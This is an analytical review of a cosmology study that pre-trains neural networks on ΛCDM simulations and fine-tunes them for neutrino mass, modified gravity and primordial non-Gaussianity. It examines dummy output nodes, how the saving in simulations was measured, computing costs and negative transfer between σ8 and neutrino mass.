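Fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate than pre-training, because large steps could quickly destroy what the network had learned. It also takes far fewer steps. With 22,000 ΛCDM simulations, an epoch has 688 batches, so pre-training can take up to 688,000 steps. With 50 neutrino simulations, an epoch has two batches, so fine-tuning takes at most 2,000 steps.

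The study does not give the range of learning rates for networks trained from scratch. It was presumably the same wide range used in pre-training. If so, these networks could have learning rates up to 100 times higher than any fine-tuned network. This could affect the comparison, because Saoulis and colleagues found that a low fine-tuning rate alone had made their transferred network slightly less accurate than one trained directly.

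### Three designs for transfer

The researchers compared the dummy-node design with two alternatives. One has no dummy node, and the other freezes the pre-trained network and attaches a new "head", the part of a network that turns its internal results into final answers.

| Design | Outputs during pre-training | Starting point for the new parameter's output | What changes in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
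| Dummy node | ΛCDM parameters and a dummy | The dummy's weights after pre-training | All weights |
| No dummy node | ΛCDM parameters | New random weights | All weights |
| Frozen network with new head | ΛCDM parameters | A separate new network | The new network only |

For the frozen design, the researchers limited the last hidden layer to 10 units, which they had found worked best. After pre-training, they passed each beyond-ΛCDM power spectrum through the network and recorded the values of these units. They then trained a second network to estimate all the parameters, old and new, from those 10 values.

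The dummy-node design did best, followed by the design without a dummy node, and the frozen design did worst. In the neutrino test, both alternatives were less accurate than the dummy-node design when there were many simulations, and both could make the estimates of σ8 and neutrino mass even worse. The frozen design also had a higher total error across all parameters than training from scratch. It roughly matched the others only with fewer than about 100 simulations. The published comparison covers only massive neutrinos, with both kinds of power spectrum. For modified gravity and non-Gaussianity, the researchers present results only from the dummy-node design.

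The frozen design's poor result makes sense because pre-training trains the last hidden layer to keep whatever helps estimate five ΛCDM parameters. The pre-training data contain no examples of the small change in the curve's shape that would distinguish a neutrino mass from a lower σ8, so the layer isn't trained to preserve it. If the layer's 10 numbers lack that information, the new head cannot recover it, however many simulations it trains on. This matters less with very few simulations, probably because a network with 10 inputs has much less to learn than one with 79, and the shortage of examples limits all the designs.

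Experiments with images suggest the same. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) divided 1,000 categories of photographs into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half of the categories. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, but freezing the fourth to seventh layers as well clearly reduced accuracy, partly because the later layers had become specialised for the original categories. When the copied layers were allowed to keep learning, accuracy recovered, and the networks did slightly better than ones trained directly on the new categories. The frozen design in the cosmology study fixes every layer up to the last hidden one, including those likely to be most specialised.

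Freezing the pre-trained network can work better than full fine-tuning when the test data differ from the fine-tuning data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on ten image datasets. On test images similar to those used for fine-tuning, fully fine-tuned networks averaged 85% accuracy and frozen networks with a new head averaged 83%. On test images of a different kind, the fully fine-tuned networks averaged 59% and the frozen ones 66%. Krishnaraj and colleagues tested their networks only on simulations from the same set they had used for fine-tuning, where full fine-tuning has the advantage. It is unknown whether their ranking would hold for universes unlike those in that set.

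### Does the dummy node help?

Krishnaraj and colleagues included dummy nodes to provide "extra representational capacity for fine-tuning". They cite earlier work in which extra internal units, or bottleneck structures, made networks easier to transfer. That work supports their choice rather loosely. Yosinski and colleagues used no spare outputs and gave their new layers random starting weights, so their experiments are closer to the design without a dummy node.

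*Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression* (Ho, Zhao and Wandelt, 2023) uses units that can be open or closed, but they form a narrow layer inside the network through which all the information has to pass. The training method adds up the errors for different numbers of open units, so the units learn to carry information, with the most important in the first few. A closed unit cannot "propagate gradients back to previous layers", and a dummy node is, in effect, closed throughout pre-training.

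The paper's use of "bottleneck" is also confusing. The word normally means a layer with fewer units than the input or output, but a dummy node makes the output layer wider. The only design with a deliberately narrow layer was the frozen one, which performed worst. The abstract's statement that bottleneck structures performed best makes sense only if dummy nodes count as bottlenecks.

One can go further and work out from the published description what a dummy node is able to do. The authors do not make this analysis themselves. In the neutrino test, the dummy is the sixth output:

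ŷ₆ = s(w₆·h + b₆)

where h is the list of values from the last hidden layer, w₆ is the list of the dummy's weights and b₆ is its bias. The pre-training error, E, depends only on the first five outputs, so changing ŷ₆ has no effect on it: ∂E/∂ŷ₆ = 0. By the chain rule, the gradient for the dummy's weights is

∂E/∂w₆ = (∂E/∂ŷ₆) ŷ₆(1 − ŷ₆) h = 0

so the dummy learns nothing from the data. The gradient that passes back through the dummy to the hidden layers contains the same zero:

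(∂E/∂ŷ₆) ŷ₆(1 − ŷ₆) w₆ = 0

Because the sixth output does not affect pre-training, the hidden layers learn exactly what they would have learned without it, given the same settings and random numbers. They therefore cannot reserve capacity for new physics. When fine-tuning starts, the networks pre-trained with and without the sixth output have the same shape, with six outputs each. They differ only in the starting values of the sixth output's weights and bias, which are at most 501 numbers out of about 544,000 in the largest network.

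Only weight decay can change the dummy during pre-training. Because the gradient is zero, AdamW multiplies each of the dummy's weights by 1 − αλ at every step, where α is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. After n steps, the weights are (1 − αλ)ⁿ times their random starting values. With the common defaults of α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, 100 epochs on 22,000 simulations would roughly halve them. A learning rate ten times higher would shrink them to about a thousandth of their starting values.

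Even this depends on how the researchers wrote their code. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, its optimisers take a step when a weight's gradient is zero but skip the weight when it has no gradient. If the dummy shares one table of weights with the other outputs, as is usual, its gradient is zero and its weights shrink. If the code defines the dummy as a separate layer that is never used to calculate the error, it has no gradient and its weights keep their random starting values. The two designs would then differ only by chance. The researchers do not name the library they used.

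Shrunken weights could still be useful. An output with weights and a bias near zero gives an estimate of 0.5 for every universe, or about 0.5 eV for neutrino mass. This is the best guess possible without looking at the data, because the masses are spread evenly over the range. An output with larger random weights may start with much worse estimates.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, found that the error at the start of fine-tuning largely determines how much the pre-trained layers change, with a larger error causing more change. Kumar and colleagues show that the gradient for the pre-trained layers is also proportional to the head's weights. For both reasons, a shrunken dummy node would disturb the hidden layers less at first, which would give training some time to find a useful direction for the new output.

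This may not make a large difference. Kumar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning distorts pre-trained layers holds even for a head that starts at exactly zero, so small weights do not prevent the distortion. Their proof, however, covers a simple linear network with an entirely new head, whereas here five of the six outputs are already trained. AdamW also largely ignores the overall size of a gradient, so a smaller push from the new output would mainly give the other five outputs more influence over the direction in which the hidden weights move, and would not shorten each step much.

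Ren and colleagues recommend training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network, but ending this first stage before the head has fully converged, because the pre-trained layers often need to change somewhat. They clearly need to change in the neutrino test.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a similar-looking case, a network with several pre-trained hidden units and one new unit with small random weights. It reports that training the head first "only delays feature distortion". But the new unit there is hidden, so it gives the network an additional feature to compute with, which is much closer to extra representational capacity than a spare output is.

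The measured advantage of the dummy node could therefore come from a gentler start, an unreported difference in the code, or chance. Chance is a serious possibility because adding an output can change the random numbers that set the starting weights, and the two searches may have settled on pre-trained networks with different shapes. The study's error bars show the spread among the ten best fine-tuned models, which may not reflect how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pre-training. Yamamoto and Bayer later averaged each result over three runs with independent starting weights.

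A direct test would need little computation and no new simulations. One could take a single pre-trained network, add the new output with weights of several sizes, fine-tune each version with the same settings, and repeat this for several pre-trained networks. If the size of the weights explained the advantage, cosmologists would not need dummy nodes. They could pre-train one ΛCDM network without deciding in advance what new physics to look for, and add an output with small weights for each new parameter later.

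## How the saving in simulations was measured

Krishnaraj and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of beyond-ΛCDM simulations and plotted the error on the test set against that number. They drew one curve for networks trained from scratch and one for each amount of pre-training. To find the saving, one chooses an error E and reads off how many simulations each kind of network needs to reach it:

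saving = N(from scratch) / N(pre-trained)

If training from scratch takes 1,000 neutrino simulations to reach a given error and fine-tuning takes 100, the saving is a factor of ten. This ratio counts only beyond-ΛCDM simulations, not the thousands of ΛCDM simulations used for pre-training, and it does not measure computing time.

Most of these plots show the total MSE. The study gives no formula for it, but the axis labels imply that it is the sum of the separate errors after each parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For massive neutrinos, the rescaled errors add up to between about 0.13 and 0.27, close to the range of 0.14 to 0.26 marked on the axis for the total.

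### A large saving can mean a modest gain in accuracy

The neutrino curves run from roughly 50 simulations to 1,400, which is all of that set's training simulations. Over this 28-fold increase, the total MSE falls by less than half, even if a single curve spans the full error axis. On average, ten times as many simulations lower the total MSE by about a third. So if a pre-trained network needs a tenth as many simulations to reach the same error as a network trained from scratch, its total MSE is about a third lower when both use the same number of simulations. Since the MSE is an average of squares, the typical error is about a fifth lower.

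Flat curves also make the saving hard to measure precisely. At this average slope, a 5% change in the total error corresponds to a 30% change in the number of simulations, and to a larger change where the curves are flatter.

The count also excludes the 300 validation simulations. Including them raises the totals in the example above to 400 and 1,300 simulations, which reduces the saving to a factor of about three. A smaller validation set would bring the saving closer to a factor of ten but would make the stopping point less reliable.

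### What each point shows

Each point on the curves is the median error of the ten best models from Optuna's search for good settings. The error bars run from the 16th to the 84th percentile of those ten. The paper does not state whether the models were ranked by validation error or test error. Ranking by test error would make all the results look slightly better than they should, because the models would have been chosen partly for their performance on the test set.

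These narrow bars are to be expected, because the ten models all scored well and probably have similar settings, given how Optuna searches. The bars therefore show how much the choice among good settings matters. An independent repeat would also draw a different set of training simulations, pre-train a new network and start from new random weights. Krishnaraj and colleagues report no such repeats.

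The random choice of simulations matters most at the left of the plots, where pre-training should help most. A random selection of 50 neutrino simulations contains about five with an Mν above 0.9 eV, but it could easily contain three or seven. That variation could shift the error by several per cent, which would change the saving considerably because the curves are so flat. The reported factor is best treated as a rough estimate.

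### Total error in each test

The results for the preferred design, with dummy nodes, were as follows:

| Test | Total error after pre-training | Parameters that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Massive neutrinos, power spectrum | Lower, with almost ten times fewer simulations needed for a given error | Some ΛCDM parameters, when simulations were very scarce |
| Massive neutrinos, marked power spectrum | Lower, but the authors give no factor | Some parameters, while σ8 and Mν became worse with few simulations |
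| Modified gravity, power spectrum | Lower, especially with few simulations | ΛCDM parameters other than σ8 |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity, power spectrum | Lower | All except σ8 and Ωb |
| Local non-Gaussianity, power spectrum | Nearly the same | None |

The 2025 text gives a numerical saving for only one specific test, the one in the first row, reported as "almost an order of magnitude" fewer simulations. In the conclusions the figure is "up to an order of magnitude", and in the June 2026 press release it is "more than a factor of ten". The journal version may contain a stronger result, but the 2025 text does not support "more than".

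According to the main text, pre-training always lowered the total error in the neutrino tests. For the marked power spectrum, however, the parameter-by-parameter results in the appendix show no "significant advantage at any number of training simulations". Both can be true if small improvements in several parameters add up to a visible drop in the total error, but applying the factor of ten to this input would be a mistake.

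Most of these results come from networks pre-trained on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations, nearly all of the 70% set aside for training. The study also tested pre-training on 2,000 simulations and, in the appendix, on 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. It reports that 2,000 were enough to help "in all examples" and that 22,000 helped more. The local non-Gaussianity test must be an exception, because the study found no benefit there. The ΛCDM parameters are fixed in that test's simulations, so a network trained from scratch only has to learn five constants and the effect of fNL, and knowing how the power spectrum responds to Ωm or ns doesn't help.

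It makes sense that 2,000 simulations already help. The pre-trained network has to learn how five parameters shape a fairly smooth curve, and the first few thousand examples presumably teach it most of what it can pass on. The paper does not give a separate saving for 2,000, although the number of pre-training simulations strongly affects how much computing is needed.

### Where the improvement comes from

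A total error can fall without the network getting any better at estimating the new parameter. To judge this, it helps to know how well one could do without looking at the data at all. If a parameter is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best blind guess is always 0.5, and its MSE is

∫₀¹ (x − ½)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

A network that has learned something useful should have a lower error than a blind guess. A network can do worse than guessing if it has memorised random details of a small training set. With only 300 test simulations, chance alone can move the blind-guess error by about 5%, so an error of 0.080 or 0.087 is hard to distinguish from guessing.

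The axis labels in Krishnaraj and colleagues' plots allow a rough comparison for each parameter. The single-parameter labels are in physical units, so the table below rescales them to show how much each parameter contributes to the total. The table covers the neutrino test with the ordinary power spectrum. Its ranges are approximate because a curve can extend slightly beyond the last label.

| Parameter | Contribution to the total error, lowest to highest | Contribution of a blind guess |
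|---|---|---|
| Ωm | 0.003 to 0.014 | 0.083 |
| Ωb | 0.017 to 0.039 | 0.037 |
| h | 0.031 to 0.063 | 0.083 |
| ns | 0.013 to 0.056 | 0.083 |
| σ8 | 0.001 to 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Mν | 0.066 to 0.087 | 0.083 |

(The blind guess for Ωb is lower because this set covers only part of the range used for rescaling.)

The networks estimate σ8 and Ωm well but can barely estimate neutrino mass, Mν. The error in Mν hardly changes, and it makes up as much as half of the total error when the total is lowest. Most of the fall in the total therefore has to come from parameters whose estimates can still improve, mainly ns and h, followed by Ωb.

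This agrees with the appendix, where the authors report "little to no benefit" for σ8 and Mν from the power spectrum, even with few simulations. The almost tenfold saving therefore comes from the other four parameters, all part of the standard model. That saving is real, since a network has to learn those parameters too. But a better estimate of ns from this kind of data is unlikely to matter much to someone measuring neutrino mass, because CMB observations already determine ns far more precisely than these networks do.

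Here is the same comparison for the new parameters, this time as typical errors (the square root of the MSE) in physical units:

| New parameter | Input | Typical error on the plots | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mν | Power spectrum | 0.25 to 0.29 eV | 0.29 eV |
| Mν | Marked power spectrum | 0.19 to 0.26 eV | 0.29 eV |
| fR0 | Power spectrum | 8.1×10⁻⁵ to 9.2×10⁻⁵ | 8.7×10⁻⁵ |
| Equilateral fNL | Power spectrum | 300 to 360 | 346 |
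| Local fNL | Power spectrum | 39 to 67 | 173 |

With the ordinary power spectrum, the MSE for Mν is at best about 0.065 eV², only a fifth below that of a blind guess. The plot that includes the two weaker designs extends up to 0.095 eV², a larger error than a blind guess gives. The marked spectrum gives much lower errors, between about 0.035 and 0.070 eV², but its best typical error of 0.19 eV is still larger than the combined DESI and CMB upper limits on Mν.

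The labels for fR0 lie on both sides of the blind guess. In the modified-gravity test, Krishnaraj and colleagues found nearly identical results for fR0, Mν and σ8 with and without pre-training, and they suggest that degeneracies among these parameters are the reason. That is plausible because the effects of neutrinos and the extra force partly cancel. It also means that neither kind of network could estimate fR0 or Mν with any accuracy. Equal performance on these two parameters is therefore weak evidence that ΛCDM pre-training is harmless for modified gravity, because the estimates could hardly have been worse.

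σ8 is different, because the networks estimate it well with either kind of training. Its typical error in the modified-gravity test was about 0.026 to 0.037, compared with 0.115 for a blind guess. Pre-training might have been expected to help here, and the lack of a clear gain suggests that most of what remains to be learned about σ8 concerns how to separate it from the new physics. ΛCDM simulations contain no examples of that.

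The authors report a gain for the new parameter itself, fNL, only in the equilateral test. They write that pre-training "consistently outperforms the baseline for all parameters except σ8 and Ωb", which would include fNL. But they then suggest that a degeneracy between σ8 and fNL "may limit gains for those parameters", so it is not entirely clear how large they think the gain for fNL is.

Any such gain is small in absolute terms. The lowest label on the fNL plot corresponds to a typical error of 300, about 13% better than guessing. The highest corresponds to 360, slightly worse than guessing, although with only 150 test simulations the difference could be chance. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come because pre-trained networks are less likely to memorise a small training set, not because they find more of the signal. This would still be useful, but a network that learned to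 answer "zero" for every universe would achieve most of that benefit.

The clear improvements in this test are in Ωm, h and ns. Equilateral non-Gaussianity changes the power spectrum so little that these parameters affect it almost as they did in pre-training, so the network can keep nearly everything it learned about them. Ωb shows no gain because its value never changes in the equilateral set, and any network can learn it quickly.

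The networks could clearly estimate a new parameter from the ordinary power spectrum only in the local test, which was easy because it held everything else fixed. Pre-training did not help in that test.

### When pre-training pays for itself

Whether a saving in simulations is also a saving in computing time depends on how much longer a beyond-ΛCDM simulation takes than a ΛCDM one. Call this ratio r. Suppose that training from scratch needs N beyond-ΛCDM simulations, and that pre-training on P new ΛCDM simulations reduces this number to n. Measured in units of one ΛCDM simulation, pre-training is worthwhile if

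P + nr < Nr, or r > P / (N − n)

If pre-training cuts the number of beyond-ΛCDM simulations needed from 1,000 to 100, pre-training on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations saves computing time only when a beyond-ΛCDM simulation takes more than 24 times as long as a ΛCDM one. With 2,000 pre-training simulations, the threshold is 2.2 times, but this is optimistic because the reported saving of almost ten times is for 22,000. If pre-training on 2,000 only halved the number needed, from 1,000 to 500, the threshold would be 4 times.

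Krishnaraj and colleagues describe beyond-ΛCDM simulations as "often far more expensive" than ΛCDM ones. This is true of modified gravity. *Numerical methods and validation* (2024), the first paper in the series *Euclid preparation. Simulations and nonlinearities beyond ΛCDM*, compares the computing time of several programs. A ΛCDM simulation took about 1,000 CPU hours with the standard methods, and f(R) gravity increased this roughly tenfold in programs that solve the full equation for the extra field. One of these programs, MG-Gadget, produced the study's modified-gravity set, according to the Quijote simulations documentation. The Euclid comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude because the simulations ran on different machines with different settings. The Quijote runs also include neutrinos, which would raise the ratio.

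Neutrinos alone add much less. *A fast particle-mesh simulation of non-linear cosmological structure formation with massive neutrinos* (2020) measures the difference in a fast approximate program. Each time step took 25% longer with about as many neutrino particles as dark matter particles, and a little more than twice as long with six times as many. The program can otherwise run with very few time steps, but simulations with neutrinos needed more. Quijote uses a slower and more accurate program, in which doubling the number of particles probably about doubles the work.

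Other methods avoid neutrino particles. Neutrinos clump so weakly that a simulation can calculate their distribution from a simpler theory while it follows the dark matter in full. *MassiveNuS* (2017) uses such a method and reports almost the same computing time and memory as without neutrinos. Simulations with non-Gaussianity differ from ΛCDM simulations only in their starting ripples. Gravity then moves the particles exactly as in ΛCDM, so r should be very close to 1.

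One can turn these ratios into approximate totals. *NECOLA* (2021), which used Quijote simulations to train a different kind of network, puts their average at about 500 CPU hours each. Taking this as the figure for a ΛCDM simulation, and assuming in every case that 100 beyond-ΛCDM simulations can replace 1,000, the totals in millions of CPU hours are:

| New physics | Assumed r | From scratch | With 2,000 new ΛCDM runs | With 22,000 new ΛCDM runs | With existing ΛCDM runs |
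|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified gravity | 10 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Massive neutrinos | 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 11.1 | 0.1 |
| Non-Gaussianity | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 11.05 | 0.05 |

If researchers had to run the ΛCDM simulations for this purpose, running 22,000 of them would take more time than it saved in all three cases. Running 2,000 would save time overall only for modified gravity. For neutrinos and non-Gaussianity, it would be simpler to spend that time on the beyond-ΛCDM simulations.

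The last column is closer to the study's situation, because the ΛCDM simulations already existed in a public library, so every beyond-ΛCDM simulation avoided is a net saving, whatever the value of r. Projects can also share the same ΛCDM simulations. The threshold for 22,000 simulations is 24 times when they serve one kind of new physics, but it falls to about 8 if the same set serves three kinds and each saves 900 runs.

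However, an existing set is useful only if it resembles the simulations the new project needs. A survey analysis may require a larger box, finer resolution or realistic galaxies, and the more its simulations differ from Quijote, the more the network has to relearn. A team could then have to run a new ΛCDM set, although it would probably want one anyway to measure the standard parameters.

For the ordinary power spectrum, an emulator is an alternative to transfer learning. An emulator is a fast program that learns from simulations to predict the power spectrum for any choice of parameters. The Euclid comparison cites emulators for modified gravity that needed only a few thousand CPU hours of approximate simulations in total, less than a single full f(R) simulation in the same comparison. They predict the ratio of the power spectrum with new physics to the ΛCDM one, and many of the approximations'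 inaccuracies cancel out in that ratio. More accurate f(R) emulators took 3.5 to 4 million CPU hours. With a suitable emulator and a realistic model of the scatter between universes, a cosmologist could generate as many training examples as a small network could use. Fine-tuning has more potential for summaries such as the marked power spectrum, for which accurate emulators are harder to find, but Krishnaraj and colleagues found the least convincing gains there.

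## Negative transfer and the confusion of neutrino mass with clustering strength

In one part of the study, pre-trained networks estimated both σ8 and the neutrino mass Mν less accurately than networks trained from scratch, a problem machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. It occurred when the networks used the marked power spectrum, which gives more weight to emptier regions, and had few neutrino simulations to learn from.

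### What counts as negative transfer

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace the first study of the problem to 2005. Early descriptions were informal: knowledge from one task can hurt performance on another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave an exact definition. Let A be a training method, S the data from the old task, T the data from the new task, and R the expected error on the new task. The negative transfer gap is

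gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the method gets no old data. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive.

In the cosmology study, S is the set of ΛCDM simulations, T is a set of neutrino simulations, and R is the mean squared error. The gap depends on the number of simulations in T and on which parameter's error one measures. The same network can therefore show negative transfer for σ8 but a benefit for the total error.

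Wang and colleagues require the same method to be used with and without the pre-training data, because otherwise the method itself could cause the difference. The study meets this condition only roughly, since the fine-tuned networks had a lower range of learning rates and probably kept the architecture chosen in pre-training. The frozen design fits the definition worst. Without ΛCDM data, its new head would read ten numbers from an untrained network, and it would almost certainly do worse than the pre-trained version. On a strict reading, then, the frozen design may not show negative transfer. Krishnaraj and colleagues instead compared it with an ordinary network trained from scratch. This comparison is more useful because a cosmologist would otherwise use such a network, but some of the drop in performance may come from the frozen design and not from ΛCDM pre-training.

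Several other problems look similar, and each needs a different comparison to reveal it:

| Problem | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| Negative transfer | The pre-trained network does worse on neutrino universes than one trained from scratch on the same neutrino simulations |
| Forgetting | The network does worse on ΛCDM universes after fine-tuning than before |
| Overfitting | The network does much worse on new neutrino universes than on those it trained on |
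| No benefit | The pre-trained network and the one trained from scratch do equally well |

*The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026), a paper on small language models, uses "negative transfer" more loosely, for any loss of performance after fine-tuning, whether on the new task or on general tests. It often measures the loss against the model before fine-tuning, and its usage includes forgetting. Krishnaraj and colleagues report no tests of their fine-tuned networks on ΛCDM universes, so it is unknown how much the networks forgot. Any large network trained on 50 examples may overfit, but overfitting contributes to negative transfer only if starting from pre-trained weights makes it worse.

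Pre-training clearly gave no benefit in the test with local non-Gaussianity, in which the ΛCDM parameters never change, but it did no harm either.

### Where the damage appeared

The damage was greatest with the fewest neutrino simulations. The total error still fell with the preferred dummy-node design, which is possible because σ8 contributes little to it. The labels on Krishnaraj and colleagues' plots for the marked spectrum give a rescaled σ8 error of at most about 0.014, while the total runs from 0.10 to 0.20.

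The total can fall slightly, which looks like an overall improvement, even when the network has become worse at measuring the neutrino mass. Suppose, hypothetically, that pre-training raises the contribution of σ8 from 0.010 to 0.012 and that of Mν from 0.065 to 0.070, which adds 0.007 to the total. If the contributions of h and ns start at 0.045 and 0.030, both within the plotted ranges, reducing each by 10% subtracts 0.0075. The total then falls by 0.0005.

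Massara and colleagues forecast that the marked spectrum would improve estimates of σ8 by a factor of about seven over the ordinary one, but the networks showed no such improvement. Typical σ8 errors on the plots run from about 0.016 to 0.047 with the marked spectrum and from 0.014 to 0.042 with the ordinary one. The plot labels do not distinguish pre-trained networks from those trained from scratch, and the forecasts apply near one known universe, so negative transfer cannot account for the whole shortfall. Still, the networks evidently learned to use only a small part of the extra information.

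The frozen design, by contrast, raised even the total error, and it did relatively worse as the number of neutrino simulations grew. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. It analyses a simple method that learns a new task from features a network acquired on an old one. Transfer helps most when data for the new task are scarce. With plentiful data, learning from scratch can work better, because the old features do not quite fit the new task, a limitation that a frozen network shares.

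In the preferred design, the whole network can change, so enough examples can correct what it learned in pre-training, but this is difficult with only a few dozen.

### The proposed cause

Krishnaraj and colleagues attribute the damage to a degeneracy, meaning that changes in σ8 and Mν alter the data in nearly the same way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Neutrino mass and σ8 both affect the spectrum at short wavelengths.
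2. Every pre-training universe has massless neutrinos, so the network learns to use these short-wavelength features to estimate σ8.
3. In the neutrino simulations, the same features also depend on Mν. The network has to "unlearn" part of its old rule and find other evidence for σ8.
4. With few neutrino simulations, it does this poorly, and the estimates of both parameters suffer.

They argue that the ordinary power spectrum avoids negative transfer because it contains little information about neutrino mass, so the neutrinos' effect is too weak to disturb what the network has learned.

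There is good independent evidence that σ8 and Mν are hard to separate. Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Neutrino Mass by Combining Matter Clustering, Halos, and Voids*, used 23,000 Quijote simulations to forecast how precisely different measurements could determine the parameters. The ordinary power spectrum alone gave an error of 0.77 eV on Mν. They then added counts of dark matter halos (dense clumps held together by gravity) by mass, and of voids by size. Each count alone gave a larger error on Mν, 1.6 eV for halos and 1.1 eV for voids. But all three measurements together gave an error of only 0.018 eV, and the error on σ8 fell from 0.014 to 0.0015. The combination works so well because the parameters trade off against each other differently in each measurement.

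The same forecast shows that the confusion involves more than two parameters. With the ordinary spectrum alone, the errors on h and ns are each about 0.5, larger than the 0.4 range over which the study varies each one. Krishnaraj and colleagues also name Ωm as part of the confusion in their appendix.

In the forecast's simulations, Bayer and colleagues held σ8 at 0.834 while they raised Mν from 0 to 0.4 eV. Neutrinos weaken the growth of structure, so keeping σ8 the same requires larger initial density fluctuations. If the training simulations define σ8 the same way, as seems likely, it already includes the overall weakening that neutrinos cause, and a network that returns a lower σ8 because neutrinos have weakened clustering is correct. The confusion must then come from how neutrinos change the shape of the spectrum at a given σ8, which a network trained on ΛCDM would misattribute to that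 model's parameters.

*Beware of Fake νs* (Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak, 2021) also tested how closely a universe without massive neutrinos can match one with them. It compared a "real" simulation with an Mν of 0.15 eV to a "fake" one with massless neutrinos. The researchers gave both the same random pattern of ripples, but adjusted the strengths of the ripples in the fake universe so that simple theory predicted the same power spectrum today. For matter other than neutrinos, the final power spectra agreed to about 0.1% down to wavelengths of about 6 Mpc/h, and the waves lined up even more closely. The marked spectra agreed too. When the researchers included the neutrinos and matched the spectra of all matter instead, the marked spectra differed at every wavelength.

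This only partly supports the first step of the argument. The fake universe needed ripples with a special, neutrino-like spectrum, which a change in σ8 alone would not produce. The experiment is more informative about the source of the marked spectrum's extra sensitivity, which is a three-dimensional map of all matter, including neutrinos. Krishnaraj and colleagues suggest that transfer could be easier with galaxy surveys or gravitational lensing, because these are less sensitive to Mν. That may be true, but the reason would be that these observations contain less information about neutrino mass.

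### Why the less informative spectrum escapes

The degeneracy between σ8 and Mν does not easily explain the negative transfer. The marked spectrum separates the two parameters much better than the ordinary spectrum does, yet it is the one that shows negative transfer. If the degeneracy alone were the cause, the effect should be stronger in the ordinary spectrum.

A more relevant question is how far an estimate of σ8 goes wrong if one ignores neutrinos, as a network trained only on ΛCDM does. The published forecasts allow a rough answer. Suppose an analyst fits ΛCDM to a universe whose true neutrino mass is Mν. In the usual approximation of bell-curve errors, the resulting shift in σ8 is at most

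|shift in σ8| ≤ (error on σ8 / error on Mν) × Mν

where both errors come from a forecast that treats all the parameters as unknown. The shift reaches this limit if the errors on σ8 and Mν are perfectly correlated. With Massara and colleagues' forecasts for all matter and an Mν of 0.5 eV, the limits are:

| Input | Calculation | Largest shift in σ8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power spectrum | (0.013 / 0.83) × 0.5 | 0.008 |
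| Marked power spectrum | (0.0019 / 0.017) × 0.5 | 0.056 |

With the ordinary spectrum, ignoring neutrinos shifts σ8 by less than 0.014, the smallest typical error on the plots, so the rule the network learned earlier remains nearly good enough and it has little to unlearn. With the marked spectrum, the shift could exceed the largest typical error, 0.047. These shifts are upper limits from forecasts made around a single set of cosmological parameters, and the forecasts let h and ns vary more than the simulations do. Even so, they support the study's explanation of why only the marked spectrum shows negative transfer.

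Negative transfer seems to arise because one feature of the data responds to both neutrino mass and clustering strength. The ΛCDM simulations used for pre-training cannot reveal this overlap because neutrino mass is fixed in them. Other features may well distinguish the two parameters, but pre-training does not teach the network to use them for this.

### A worked example

A toy model with two measurements makes this concrete. Let s stand for σ8 and m for Mν, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the signal at short wavelengths, y, and the signal at long wavelengths, z, are

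y = 2s + m
z = 2s + 0.2m

Both respond equally to s, but y responds five times as strongly to m. (The numbers are arbitrary, and so is the choice to let m raise the signals.)

During pre-training, m is always 0, so y and z both equal 2s. The rules s = y/2 and s = z/2 are then both perfect, and any mixture of them, such as s = (y + z)/4, fits the pre-training data equally well. In practice, a network would probably rely more on y, because a simulation box contains many more short waves than long ones, so the average strength of the short waves scatters less.

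Now take a universe with s = 0.5 and m = 0.4, which gives y = 1.4 and z = 1.08. The rule s = y/2 returns 0.7, far too high. The correct rules are

s = 0.625z − 0.125y
m = 1.25(y − z)

and they return 0.5 and 0.4. The weight on y in the rule for s has changed from +0.5 to −0.125. Once z provides the main evidence for s, y serves to correct for the small effect of m on z.

The correct rule also works in universes without neutrino mass, where y equals z and the rule again gives s = y/2. So the network does not have to forget anything true about ΛCDM to learn it.

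So far, this shows only that the old rule is wrong. Negative transfer requires more: starting from the old rule has to be worse than starting from nothing. That can happen too. Suppose s and m are spread evenly over their ranges and one trains a weighted sum of y and z by plain gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Most of the variation in the data consists of y and z rising or falling together. Their difference is only 0.8m, so it varies much less. As a result, training corrects errors in the combined weight on y and z about 30 times faster than errors in how that weight is divided between them. The excess squared error in s then develops as follows, if each rule can also adjust a constant freely:

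| Starting rule for s | At the start | After the fast part of training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (from scratch) | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| y/2 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| (y + z)/4 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| z/2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A network that starts from y/2 begins well ahead of one trained from scratch but soon falls behind. The network trained from scratch quickly learns roughly equal weights on y and z, which is closer to the correct rule than y/2. After that, both errors shrink slowly at the same rate, and the pre-trained network's error remains about 2.6 times as large. With enough training, both errors reach zero. A network that had happened to learn z/2 would have stayed ahead throughout.

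Unlike the toy model, real training uses AdamW, which changes the relative speed at which a network learns different things, and hidden layers, which let σ8 and Mν share features. If those layers preserve y but little of the difference between y and z, the estimate of m also gets worse. The toy model only shows that the proposed cause can produce negative transfer, and that the effect depends on which of several equally good ΛCDM rules the network has learned.

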